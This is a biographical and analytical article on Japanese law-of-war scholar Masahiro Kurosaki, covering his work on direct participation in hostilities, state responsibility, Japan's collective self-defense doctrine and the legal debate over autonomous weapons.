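# Masahiro Kurosaki: career and work of a Japanese scholar of the law of war

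## Training and first years at the National Defense Academy, 2008 to 2017

Masahiro Kurosaki (黒﨑将広) is a Japanese international lawyer who writes on when states may use force and on the law that binds them once they do. He began teaching in 2008 at the National Defense Academy of Japan, the college for the country's future military officers, and has since moved to Tohoku University in Sendai. His author biography on Lawfare, an American site for national security law (*Masahiro Kurosaki*), lists him as a professor at the Academy from 2022 to 2026 and now at Tohoku, where the law faculty's page (*黒﨑 将広*) also lists him as a professor. His personal page still showed the old post in June 2026. He probably moved around 1 April 2026, when the Japanese fiscal year began. KAKEN, the national database of research grants, lists him at the Academy in fiscal 2025 (*黒崎 将広*) and, in a newer version of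 the record, at Tohoku in 2026 (*Kurosaki Masahiro*).

Kurosaki came to the Academy from a doctoral course at the University of Tokyo. He was a lecturer until 2011 and an associate professor until 2022. He was also a visiting fellow at the Stockton Center, the international law institute of the US Naval War College, during fiscal 2017 (April 2017 to March 2018). The center holds yearly talks with the staff college of Japan's navy, according to the U.S. Naval War College's *Naval War College Stockton Center JMSDF hold talks on gray zone conflicts*. He held a second visiting fellowship at the Grotius Centre for international law in Leiden, but gives no year for it. Leiden University's *Masahiro Kurosaki* lists him as an external doctoral candidate with a project on state responsibility in the law of armed conflict, but gives no dates and mentions no degree.

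The Academy belongs to the Ministry of Defense. Its cadets take a university degree alongside military training and then become officers in the Ground, Maritime or Air Self-Defense Force, the forces Japan keeps under a constitution that renounces war. A lawyer who teaches there is therefore teaching people who may have to apply the law of war themselves. The Academy also has a graduate school of security studies and a research center. Its *防衛大学校 グローバルセキュリティセンターでの安全保障関連研究* describes the center, whose divisions include ones for unmanned aircraft and cyber operations. According to Just Security's *Yusuke Saito*, Saito graduated from the Academy in 2004, commanded a destroyer, worked on space law and autonomous weapons for the Joint Staff, and later taught at the Stockton Center.

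### The law in outline

If one country fires a missile at a neighbor's naval port and kills dockworkers, the law on the use of force determines whether it had any right to fire. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions: self-defense against an armed attack, and action authorized by the Security Council. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, determines whether the choice of target and the way it attacked were lawful. That depends on whether the port was a military target and whether the expected harm to the dockworkers was excessive compared with the military gain. The answers are independent, so a state can commit war crimes while defending itself against aggression, or start an illegal war and still obey the rules on how to fight it.

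Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaches the law of war must stop the breach and make good the damage. Criminal guilt belongs to individuals, whom the International Criminal Court in The Hague tries for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, often called the "core crimes" (Keio University, 2026). Japan joined the Court in October 2007, a few months before Kurosaki started teaching. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* treats a strike like the one on the port as a difficult case where the two kinds of liability intersect. A prosecutor has to prove what the commander knew and intended. A claim against the state generally requires only a breach and a link between the state and the act, so a state can owe reparation for an attack even if nobody is imprisoned for it.

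### Translating the Red Cross guidance

Two years after he arrived, Kurosaki took up the question of when a civilian becomes a lawful target. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the main written rules on attacks, protects civilians except while they "take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that no treaty defines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held five expert meetings on the phrase between 2003 and 2008, and in 2009 published an interpretation by its legal adviser Nils Melzer.

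Melzer proposed three tests, all of which an act must meet. It must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a joint operation of which the act is an integral part. The act's purpose must be to support one side in the conflict to the detriment of the other. If a man in a restaurant phones an air force with the position of a target, his act would probably meet all three.

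An ordinary civilian regains protection once the act, including the journey home, is over, but a member of an organized armed group whose standing job is to fight (Melzer's term is "continuous combat function") remains a target until he gives up that job. Melzer argued that even against a target, troops may use no more force than the situation requires. If they firmly control the area around the restaurant, for example, they may be able to arrest the man instead of killing him.

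Kurosaki commented on this to Melzer in person in June 2010, at a meeting of the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), a Tokyo think tank. According to JIIA's record of the meeting, *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), he thought the clarification useful to soldiers as well as civilians but doubted that states would accept it as existing law. He also asked whether anyone could separate a "continuous combat function" from direct participation, and whether a soldier with only a moment to decide could apply the tests at all. Melzer replied that the text was never meant to be binding, and that military experts found it too strict and humanitarian experts too lax. He added that Colombia had already written rules of engagement based on it.

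Kurosaki's doubt about acceptance has proved fairly well founded. The United States, other governments and several experts have criticized the "revolving door", the idea that a civilian can repeatedly lose and regain protection. Nishino examines this idea in *国際人道法における文民の保護の喪失と回復*.

Despite his objections of 2010, Kurosaki translated the text into Japanese. In his afterword to the Japanese version of Melzer (2012), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, he writes that it is mainly for commanders and staff officers of the Self-Defense Forces, and repeats that not all of it is settled law. He recommends it for practical reasons. If Japanese troops ever act against the guidance, he writes, the ICRC will at once condemn them for breaking the law as the ICRC sees it, and Japan's diplomats cannot ignore the ICRC's influence. He argues that officers who have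 never seen combat should therefore know in advance how the ICRC will judge them. He adds that aid workers could use the text to learn which behavior might make them targets.

### State responsibility: from compensation to enforcement

Kurosaki's first national research grant as principal investigator was on the same subject as his Leiden project. According to KAKEN, the grant was for 3.64 million yen and ran from April 2014 to March 2018. In the final report, *State Responsibility in International Humanitarian Law*, Kurosaki (2018) begins by saying that since the 1990s lawyers had written a great deal about the criminal guilt of individuals but little about the responsibility of states. Their work on states mostly concerned compensation, and in Japan the claims of individual war victims in particular.

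The law itself began with compensation. Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which Minai (2021) quotes in *Re-Excavation of Fault in Article 3 of the 1907 Hague Convention IV*, makes a belligerent that breaks the rules "liable to make compensation", if the case demands, and responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeated the rule almost unchanged in 1977. Under this rule, a belligerent owes compensation to its enemy, and states outside the war have no part in it.

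Kurosaki's next grant extended the subject to new technologies. His report on it, *The Contemporary Significance of State Responsibility in Ensuring Compliance* (2022), describes how international criminal courts began to apply the law of armed conflict in the 1990s and lawyers came to see its rules as peremptory, meaning that they protect a common interest and that no state may contract out of them. Sato, in *Protecting and promoting public interests in the international community*, describes the same change in international law as a whole, which until the nineteenth century was little more than dealings between pairs of states.

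The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, gave a general form to the newer idea that responsibility is a way of getting states to obey the law as well as of repairing harm afterwards. They let states other than the victim demand that a wrongdoer stop, and they give every state duties when another seriously breaches a peremptory rule. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments cite many of them as customary law.

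Kurosaki set out to study cases where the general Articles and the particular treaties do not match. He identified four places where they may conflict.

| Issue | 2001 Articles | Treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count as the state's | State organs (Article 4); people under its "effective control" (Article 8) | "Armed forces" (Additional Protocol I, Article 43); a test of "overall control" implicit in the Geneva Conventions |
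| Helping another state to break the law | Aid or assistance (Article 16) | Complicity in genocide; the ban on assisting the use of cluster munitions |
| What the wrongdoer owes | Full reparation (Article 31) | Compensation that may be less than full (1907 Convention, Article 3; Additional Protocol I, Article 91) |
| What other states must do about serious breaches | Cooperation and non-recognition (Article 41) | Additional Protocol I, Article 89; cooperation with the International Criminal Court |

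International courts have disagreed about how much control makes a state responsible for an armed group's acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contras, whom it had armed and financed, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only overall control, which a state has if it helps to organize and plan the group's operations in general. A state could therefore be responsible for a militia's acts under the second test but not the first. Kurosaki's examples were contractors who take part in drone strikes or cyber operations.

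Article 55 of the 2001 Articles lets a special rule prevail over the general one, but international law has no list of which rules are special. Kurosaki did not share many lawyers' assumption that the law of armed conflict is always special, and he had a good counterexample. When the International Court of Justice advised in 2004 on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, it worked out the consequences from the general law of responsibility. He concluded that each issue has to be examined separately, using drafting records, judgments and what states do. The method is sound but slow, and it does not by itself produce a general theory.

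### Impunity and the states outside the Court

He first worked on the issue in the last row of the table. States that have not joined the International Criminal Court owe it no cooperation under its statute, even though the crimes it tries concern the whole international community. In his *2014 Fiscal Year Research-status Report*, Kurosaki called this one of the causes of impunity. Russia later became the obvious example. After the invasion of Ukraine, Chuo University (2022) pointed out that most of the evidence against a senior Russian official would be in Russia, which has no duty to help investigators or hand over a suspect.

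Kurosaki looked to Article 41 for a way around the gap. Under that article, when a state seriously breaches a peremptory rule, all other states must cooperate by lawful means to end the breach, must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful, and must not help to maintain it. These duties do not depend on membership in the Court. He reasoned that if the law of armed conflict is peremptory, a serious violation creates duties for non-members too, and one can then ask what those duties require for punishing the crimes.

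He presented the idea in Canberra in July 2014, at a joint conference of the American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand, and Japanese societies of international law. The paper grew into a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, *The Fight against Impunity for Core International Crimes* (2017). Its subtitle refers to what networks of experts contribute to "aggravated state responsibility", which carries heavier consequences for the gravest wrongs. *The Juridical Consequences of Core Crimes* links these consequences mainly to cases where the state is itself an active perpetrator.

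The argument is attractive because it needs no new treaty, but several of its steps are weak. One is the premise that the law of armed conflict is peremptory. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but the judges called the fundamental rules "intransgressible" and expressly left open whether they were peremptory. In 2022 the International Law Commission listed the "basic rules" of this law as peremptory, which supports his argument for massacres and torture but much less for other violations.

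The duty to cooperate was even less settled when he began. The Commission had conceded in 2001 that general international law might not yet contain such a duty, and it did not describe the duty as recognized until 2022. A similar debate continues over the Geneva Conventions, whose first article commits states to "ensure respect" for them. Yamaguchi (2022), in *武力紛争当事者による国際人道法の尊重を確保する第三国の義務*, notes that people commonly discuss the responsibility of outside states as political or moral, while some scholars, and some states in their practice, treat it as a legal duty.

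Even a firm duty to end a breach would not obviously require a state to hand over a suspect once the breach has ended. Article 41 also applies only to breaches by states, so it does not cover the crimes of a rebel group that no state controls. Kurosaki presented the idea as a possibility to explore, which seems about right. It gives non-members of the Court a good reason not to shelter or assist perpetrators while the crimes go on, but it does not give them the obligations of members.

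### Who fights for a state

In the later years of the grant he turned to questions that come before responsibility, including when an international armed conflict begins. The law of armed conflict mostly applies only from that point. He spoke on the question in Nagoya in September 2015 and published an article on it the next year in the *Journal of International Law and Diplomacy*, Japan's main journal in the field. He suspected that the law as judges read it afterwards, when they assign blame, might not work as a standard for governments that have to act at the time. He had raised a similar worry about soldiers with Melzer.

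The other question Kurosaki studied was who may lawfully fight for a state, and how that relates to whose acts the state is responsible for. In his *2017 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, he traced the modern dispute over "unlawful combatants" to *Ex parte Quirin*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court allowed a military commission to try German saboteurs who had landed from submarines and discarded their uniforms. The case shows that someone can act for a state without being a lawful combatant, since Germany had sent the saboteurs but they still lost the protection that lawful combatants have. At the Stockton Center, he worked on this question alongside cyber operations, where it is especially hard to identify the state behind an act. He published part of this work in April 2018 in a Japanese commentary, written with Kazuhiro Nakatani and Keiko Kono, on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*,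 a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts.

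## Japan's right of self-defense and the alliance with the United States, 2016 to 2020

From 2016 Kurosaki also worked on the law on the use of force, particularly a legal problem in Japan's alliance with the United States. Japan's constitution and statutes allow it less force than international law does. The United States has different domestic rules and interprets international law more broadly. In a crisis, one government might think it was entitled to use force when the other did not.

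He took this up with Columbia Law School. Between 2017 and 2019, Columbia's Center for Japanese Legal Studies and the Academy's Center for Global Security sponsored three workshops in New York and Tokyo, mainly for lawyers and political scientists from the two countries. Kurosaki edited the resulting book, *Strengthening the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, with Nobuhisa Ishizuka, who runs the Columbia center, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor there. Their introduction (Ishizuka, Kurosaki and Waxman 2020) traces part of the gap between the two countries to the UN Charter. The United States holds that an older, customary right of self-defense survived the Charter, including a right to strike first against an imminent attack. Japan holds that the Charter replaced some of that custom. The book's nine chapters examine what this means for Korea, Taiwan, cyber operations and space, among other subjects.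 One contributor, Julian Ku, disagrees with Japan's caution and argues that strict limits on force could encourage aggression in the Taiwan Strait.

### The 2014 decision and the three conditions

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defense if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state uses the individual right to repel an attack on itself and the collective right to help another state that has been attacked. Japan has both rights under international law, but Article 9 of its constitution renounces war and the use of force as a way of settling international disputes. For decades the government read Article 9 as permitting only the minimum force necessary to defend Japan, which ruled out using force to defend other states.

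On July 1, 2014, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet changed this reading without changing the text. An advisory panel had recommended that Japan be able to help a close partner whenever an attack on that partner could significantly affect Japanese security. The cabinet took a narrower position, keeping the rule of minimum necessary force and arguing that some attacks on other countries now endanger Japan's own survival. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the legislation in September 2015, and it took effect on March 29, 2016. The package amended ten laws and added a new one on support for foreign forces, according to *Japan's 2015 Security Legislation* (Nasu, 2016).

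Japan may now use force only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone has launched an armed attack on Japan, or on a foreign country in a close relationship with Japan. In the second case the attack must threaten Japan's survival and pose a clear danger of overturning its people's right to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. This is the "survival-threatening situation", which Kurosaki usually calls an "existential crisis".
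2. Japan has no other appropriate way to repel the attack and protect its people.
3. Japan uses no more than the minimum force necessary for that purpose.

The cabinet decides whether a survival-threatening situation exists, and the Diet has to approve, normally in advance.

The third condition, that Japan use only the minimum force necessary, is stricter than international law because it limits where Japanese forces may fight as well as how their response compares with the attack. The government holds that using force on another state's territory generally exceeds the minimum, even if that state consents. The high seas have no sovereign, so the limit does not apply there. In *Japan's Evolving Position on the Use of Force in Collective Self-Defense* (2018), Kurosaki concludes that Japan can contribute most at sea and perhaps in cyberspace. He thinks an attack on American or Australian ships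 in the South China Sea might even count as a survival-threatening situation, an idea close to his 2026 writing on Taiwan.

Craig Martin, a legal scholar who has written on Article 9 for years, considers the reinterpretation illegitimate. A formal amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and a referendum, and Abe's government bypassed both requirements. Martin (2017), in *The Legitimacy of Informal Constitutional Amendment*, argues that a deliberate evasion of this kind is illegitimate at the time it happens. He argues that only the most explicit popular approval can cure it, though the passage of time may slowly do so. Martin (2026), in *The Tragic Demise of Japan’s Constitutional War Constraints*, still calls the reinterpretation unconstitutional.

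Kurosaki calls the change dramatic but treats it as the law the government now works under. That is reasonable in a guide to what Japan is likely to do, and Martin's objection would not reduce Japan's rights under the Charter. The objection does matter to an ally making plans, because a later cabinet could withdraw the interpretation the same way Abe's cabinet adopted it.

### Which attack triggers which power

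Kurosaki, in *Legal Framework of Japan’s Self-Defense with the United States* (2020), his own chapter in the Columbia volume, sorts the cases mainly by place. The United States had 78 military facilities and sites in Japan in March 2019. They stand on Japanese territory, so Japan can treat an attack on one of them as an attack on itself. If the same enemy hits an American warship on the high seas, Japan needs the collective right and has to show a survival-threatening situation. His account, together with his Lawfare articles, gives roughly this scheme:

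| Event | Japan's legal basis | What Japan may do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Japan, including US bases there | Individual self-defense | Use the minimum force necessary and ask the United States for help |
| Attack on US forces elsewhere, such as a warship or Guam | Collective self-defense | Use the minimum force necessary, mainly on the high seas, if the United States asks and Japan's survival is at stake |
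| Unarmed missile falling toward Japan, with no hostile intent | "Use of weapons" under the Self-Defense Forces Act | Destroy the missile but leave the launch site alone |
| Threat of an attack that has not begun | None | Prepare and consult, without using force |

Since September 11, 2001, Japan has accepted that a "quasi-state organization" such as the Taliban, and not only a state, can commit an armed attack.

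Japan and the United States disagree about whether a state under attack must explicitly request help before another state may use force to defend it. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use collective self-defense based on its own assessment that another state has been attacked. The victim must declare that it is under attack and request assistance. Japan accepts this as customary law. The US Defense Department's manual requires the victim's consent, but not necessarily an explicit request.

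This disagreement gained practical importance in early 2018, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Trump administration was considering a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack on a North Korean facility in response to a missile or nuclear test. Two American military lawyers, Shane Reeves and Robert Lawless, argued on Lawfare that such a strike could be lawful, and several other experts disagreed. One question was whether the United States could strike in defense of Japan without asking Japan. Aurel Sari and Hitoshi Nasu thought the 1960 security treaty might allow it. Article V, which covers attacks on territory under Japan's administration, does not mention a request, and an exchange of notes exempts operations under that article from prior consultation.

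In *The 'Bloody Nose' Strategy, Self-Defense and International Law* (2018), Kurosaki calls this reading untenable. He points out that Article IV of the treaty still requires the two governments to consult, and that Article VII leaves their rights and obligations under the Charter unchanged, including, in his view, the need for a request. Article VII probably settles less than he suggests, since the United States does not accept that the law requires an express request. His better evidence is that both governments have, since 1960, described and applied the treaty as one under which the United States defends Japan when Japan is defending itself.

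The United States could still get around Japan's refusal by claiming to defend its own troops stationed there, as the retired US major general Charles Dunlap pointed out. Kurosaki takes this seriously because Japan could be responsible for aiding an illegal strike if American forces flew from Japanese bases to carry it out. This responsibility would arise under the same rule on assistance that he had studied in his work on state responsibility. Japan's protection is a separate promise that the United States will consult it before using the bases for combat elsewhere.

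Japan has no treaty duty to defend the United States in return. The government has given examples of attacks that might still justify Japanese force, including attacks on American ships carrying Japanese nationals, on warships watching for ballistic missiles near Japan, and on Guam. Its most remote example was a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, which Japan depends on for energy. It called minesweeping there the only practical exception to the ban on using force in foreign territory, which includes territorial waters.

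Nasu doubts that the Hormuz case involves collective self-defense. Mines laid to close the strait could amount to an attack on every state whose ships use it, including Japan. Japan could then clear the mines alongside the other states under its right of individual self-defense.

A related objection to the whole doctrine is that if Japan may help another state only when its own survival is at stake, its "collective" right looks like an enlarged individual one. The Court in the Nicaragua case did not require the helping state to be in danger. Kurosaki answers in a note that scholars have long disagreed about this, and cites Judge Jennings, who wrote in the same case that a helping state must be "in some measure defending itself". But Jennings was dissenting from a judgment that Japan otherwise relies on. The simpler answer is that Japan, like any state, may exercise its right more narrowly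 than international law allows.

### A missile on the launch pad

Japan's government has argued since the 1950s about how long it must wait before it defends itself. In 1956 Prime Minister Ichiro Hatoyama said the constitution could not mean that Japan should "just sit and wait for destruction" under missile attack. *The Dynamics of Japan's "Armed Attack Initiation" Doctrine and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Kurosaki 2020) explains and criticizes the doctrine the government settled on in 1970. Under this doctrine, an armed attack occurs once it has begun, even if it has done no damage yet. Neither preparation for an attack nor the mere likelihood of one counts. The government must have substantial grounds for finding a high probability of attack, judging by the international situation, the intent the opponent has shown, and the means and pattern of the attack.

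Japan may not use force against North Korea while it only tests missiles and makes general threats. Moving a missile out of storage would probably still count as preparation. Under a scenario that Shigeru Ishiba, then the defense minister, gave in 2003, Japan could conclude that an attack had begun once North Korea had announced an intention to set Tokyo ablaze and was fueling its missiles or raising them for launch. Japan could then lawfully act in individual self-defense before any launch, subject to the other two conditions. Fueling without the announcement would be a weaker case, because Japan gives most weight to hostile intent.

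For a long time, whether Japan could hit an enemy missile launcher was a theoretical question. The government held that a missile strike on an enemy base might be constitutional, but Kurosaki noted in 2018 and 2020 that it considered Japan to lack the weapons for one. In December 2022 Japan decided to acquire them. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Significance and Challenges of Possessing the Counterstrike Capability* finds it confusing that the government still calls its policy exclusively defensive. Kurosaki had expected that a more offensive policy would push Japan toward the limits of its doctrine. The new weapons do make it much more important to know exactly when an attack begins.

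If the missile were aimed at Guam, the United States could claim a right to strike as soon as it judged an attack imminent. Japan could join in only if it found that the attack on the United States had already begun, received a request, and met its own three conditions.

In practice the two tests may give the same answer. Kurosaki compares Ishiba's scenario with one that the American scholars Scott Sagan and Allen Weiner published fifteen years later. In both, North Korea is fueling long-range missiles on their launchpads, but Sagan and Weiner use theirs to illustrate *anticipatory* self-defense, which Japan rejects. Kurosaki concludes, convincingly, that Japan has never properly worked out the difference, partly because American protection allowed it to avoid doing so. Japan's position also depends on a visible stage before launch, which a solid-fuel missile on a mobile launcher may barely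 have. He raises the same worry about hypersonic weapons and cyberattacks.

The 2018 debate concerned a different case, an unarmed test missile landing in Japan. Kurosaki thought it highly unlikely that Japan would call this an armed attack without substantial evidence of hostile intent. Japan treats the scale and effects of an attack, which the Court considered in the Nicaragua case, mainly as evidence of the attacker's intent. Japan did not find an armed attack in 2004, when a submerged Chinese nuclear-powered submarine passed through its territorial waters.

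He expected Japan to shoot the missile down instead. Japanese law classes this as a "use of weapons", which the government distinguishes from the "use of force" that the Charter restricts. The government claims a customary right of "minor self-defense" against lesser infringements. Japanese scholars have criticized this claim, arguing that custom and the Charter contain the same right.

### Peacekeepers, fishing fleets and prisoners

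Kurosaki's 2017 article concerns another use of weapons short of war. The contents list of the *Japanese Yearbook of International Law*, ILA Japan's *Volume 60 (2017)*, gives its title as "The Legal Frameworks of 'Coming-To-Aid' Duty", with a subtitle on the "pluralism" of the concept of self-defense. The duty is part of peacekeeping, and Nasu explains that the 2015 laws let Japanese peacekeepers go to the aid of UN or humanitarian personnel elsewhere who are in imminent danger. They may use weapons to a reasonable extent, but may injure or kill only in self-defense or necessity as the Criminal Code defines them. These are a soldier's defenses under criminal law, separate from a state's right of self-defense under Article 51.

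Japan sends peacekeepers only where there is a ceasefire and the host state consents. Nasu doubts that these conditions will keep them away from violence, because rebels and rogue soldiers often attack civilians after their leaders have signed a ceasefire.

He sees a larger gap between policing and war. His example is a big fleet of fishing boats that enters disputed waters, guided by drones. Unless Japan declares the incursion an armed attack, its forces have to follow police rules, which may prevent them from destroying the drones. If it does, it risks a war with the state behind the fleet, whose role it may be unable to prove. Japan's approach, which Kurosaki describes as giving most weight to hostile intent, is especially awkward here because the other side is trying to hide its intent.

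Logistical support raises a similar problem. Japanese law does not treat support outside the area of actual combat as a use of force, so the Diet may examine it less closely. But Nasu argues that if Japan supplied satellite images for an unlawful targeted killing abroad, it could be responsible for assisting.

Another problem with the 2015 laws is that Japan's statute on prisoners of war applies only in an armed attack or a survival-threatening situation, whereas under international law an armed conflict exists as a matter of fact, whatever a government calls it. Nasu warns that if Japan tried to avoid escalation by denying that there was a conflict, its captured personnel would be more likely to face criminal trial abroad, without the protection due to prisoners of war.

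## Autonomous weapons and the law of targeting, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 Kurosaki turned to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them. One of them, the Phalanx, is a radar-guided naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. It has been in service since 1980, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026). Such guns mostly fire at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. The harder cases are weapons that would search for soldiers or vehicles in a town, especially "fully autonomous" ones, where no human takes part in the decision to attack.

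Kurosaki presented his first paper on the subject in 2018, at a workshop at West Point, the US Army's academy. A preprint, *Toward the Special Computer Law of Targeting*, came out in January 2019. The final version is a chapter in *Necessity and Proportionality in International Peace and Security Law* (Oxford University Press, 2020), edited by Kreß and Lawless.

### A law written for humans

Kurosaki later summed up the chapter in a footnote to *科学技術・イノベーションと国際安全保障法制* (2022), an article for the journal of Japan's Operations Research Society. The chapter, he writes, argues that lawyers should rebuild the human-centered structure of the law of armed conflict to make full use of machines' capacity to comply. Jensen, an American law professor with a similar view, quotes him in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) as calling the human-centered approach "merely a product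 of the history" of this law. Jensen reads the rules on precautions as requiring a particular analysis, which software may one day do as well as a person. He wants the law to require the best possible application of the rules, even where no human could achieve it.

The historical point is true but gives Kurosaki's argument little support, because a rule binds states until they change it, whatever its history. Additional Protocol I also addresses its main rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen recounts that the delegations negotiating this phrase worried about how much responsibility it would place on junior officers. The wording allows software to do much of the work, but the duty stays with the people who send the weapon out. To let software replace their judgment, states would need a new agreement, or at least a new reading of the Protocol that most of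 them shared.

Kurosaki was early to ask whether the law needs to change to deal with autonomous weapons. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, finds that scholars still mostly debate whether such weapons can comply with the existing law and pay too little attention to whether it needs to change.

The West Point paper was the first result of Kurosaki's grant on state responsibility and new technologies, which ran from 2018 to 2021. He says in his final report on the grant that he concentrated on two practical problems in the paper. The first was how international rules could govern states' algorithms when states keep security information secret. The second was how to make weapons review meaningful. Under this duty, a state must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful.

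### What the weapon would have to judge

The subject was less hypothetical by the time of the 2022 article. A UN panel had reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Kurosaki points out that international law does not forbid autonomy as such, and that many armies already have missiles that home in on a target after launch. He then examines the rules on attack in Additional Protocol I to show how much a machine would have to do to comply with them.

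The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. A soldier in uniform is easy to identify as a lawful target. In some situations a fighter in ordinary clothes keeps combatant status if he carries his weapons openly during the fighting and while the enemy can see him deploying for it. A soldier who is surrendering, or is too badly wounded to defend himself, may not be attacked. A civilian may be attacked only while taking a direct part in hostilities. Kurosaki knew this question from translating the Red Cross guidance.

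Objects are no easier to classify than people. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a house may qualify when a barracks does not. An attacker in doubt must presume that the person or house is civilian, so a machine would also need to measure its own uncertainty reliably.

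The rule of proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rules on precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to ensure that the attack complies with distinction and proportionality.

Kurosaki argues that all this presupposes someone who can take in a changing situation. The standard is a "reasonable military commander" with good access to the information available at the time. He cites the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the siege of Sarajevo. The judgment, however, refers to a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances. This wording suits his thesis slightly better, because the test then depends more on information than on military experience.

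A hypothetical example shows why this standard is hard to program. A drone is searching for a mobile radar, and its software has a fixed rule to attack if the strike will probably kill five civilians or fewer. It finds the radar next to an apartment building and estimates that a strike would kill four civilians.

| The rest of the situation | Fixed rule | Probable view of a reasonable commander |
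|---|---|---|
| The radar is guiding missiles at twenty of the attacker's aircraft | Attack | Attack, since the advantage is large and immediate |
| The enemy has run out of missiles, so the radar is useless | Attack | Hold fire, since four deaths are excessive for almost no gain |
| The enemy needs the radar tonight, but in twenty minutes it will be on an empty road | Attack | Wait, and avoid the deaths altogether |

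The programmers could add rules about missile stocks and road movements, but the next case might depend on something the rules don't cover, such as a ceasefire due at noon. Some militaries set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths in advance, called a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, warns that heavy reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires.

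A learning system might do better than a fixed rule because it could pick up context from thousands of examples, but someone would first have to label each example as proportionate or excessive. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, points out that this law may be vague by design, in which case labels that precise can hardly exist.

That is also a problem for Kurosaki, who thinks the use of these weapons may be unlawful unless engineers can show that the weapons match a reasonable commander. Where reasonable commanders disagree, nobody can tell whether a weapon has passed that test. The test would still be worth having for clear cases such as the useless radar, and a weapon that failed those should never be deployed.

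### The case for a ban and the replies

Campaigners for a ban argue that a machine cannot meet the standard. As Kurosaki reports their case, AI systems are black boxes that cannot show why they reached a decision, and in 2022 "explainable AI" was still only a hope. The weapon also depends on its sensors and other hardware, so good software would not be enough. If the machine makes the decision, there may be nobody to answer for a violation, a problem lawyers call the "accountability gap". Campaigners also object that leaving life and death to a machine takes the humanity out of war, but Kurosaki discusses this ethical objection only in a footnote.

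Opponents of a ban, including Nasu, accuse the campaigners of ignoring how armed forces work. They say a commander who follows the law would not approve an unpredictable weapon, because using it would plainly be a war crime. They add that the munition causes the harm, rather than autonomy itself, and that the human who decided to load it is responsible. They also note that people make mistakes, and that machines may one day protect civilians better.

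The argument about the munition is weak. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that has passed every test, and it mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier. He chose the weapon, but he has probably committed no crime, because criminal guilt normally requires intent or knowledge.

A better reply, from Heller (2023) in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, is that autonomous weapons and human soldiers do not differ significantly here. A soldier who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would probably not be guilty either. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) rejects this comparison between machine and human error. Heller is right that the gap is not new, but autonomous weapons could still widen it, because every copy of the software may contain the same fault.

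Kurosaki's earlier work on state responsibility offers a more promising answer, since a state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty. In the grant report he says that, for weapons with no human in the decision, attention has moved from punishing commanders and developers to the duties of states. These include due diligence, weapons review, and what other states must do when one fails in its duties. Some victims would still get nothing, because an attack that goes wrong after every feasible check may not breach the law.

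In August 2019 Kurosaki spoke on legal accountability for military AI at a workshop at UN headquarters in New York. In October he spoke at Edinburgh Law School on the liability of engineers and technology companies for violations of human rights and humanitarian law.

Kurosaki and Heller both think machines may come to obey the law better than soldiers do. Heller calls it only a matter of time, and relies on decades of psychological research into how bias, anger and physical limits distort decisions in combat. Kurosaki says only that it remains possible. He describes the debate as a deadlock between optimists and pessimists about technology, an assessment he borrows from the legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti.

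His caution seems wiser. Evidence that soldiers judge badly makes them easier for a machine to outperform, but it does not show that the machine will judge well. The Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* announces a chapter in which Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Woodcock question whether comparing humans with AI helps legal analysis at all. A court has to decide whether a particular attack was lawful, and a machine's better average performance would not settle that.

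Heller thinks the most persuasive objection comes from the law on the use of force. If machines reduce casualties, democracies may find it easier to go to war. Kurosaki also writes about that body of law, but the 2022 article does not discuss this objection.

### Checking the weapon after deployment

Kurosaki himself proposes to keep testing the weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Kurosaki considers the article a breakthrough because it applies in peacetime, but it requires no review once the weapon is in service.

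A legal review before deployment is usually enough for a rifle. But a system that learns from data it collects in the field may behave differently after a month of fighting than it did when the lawyers approved it. Kurosaki adds that its users also have to deal with bias in the data, insecure communications and attacks on the sensors. He therefore wants continuous review to supplement the one before deployment. Japan, the United States and four other countries had already referred to a weapon's "entire life cycle" in a joint proposal of March 2022.

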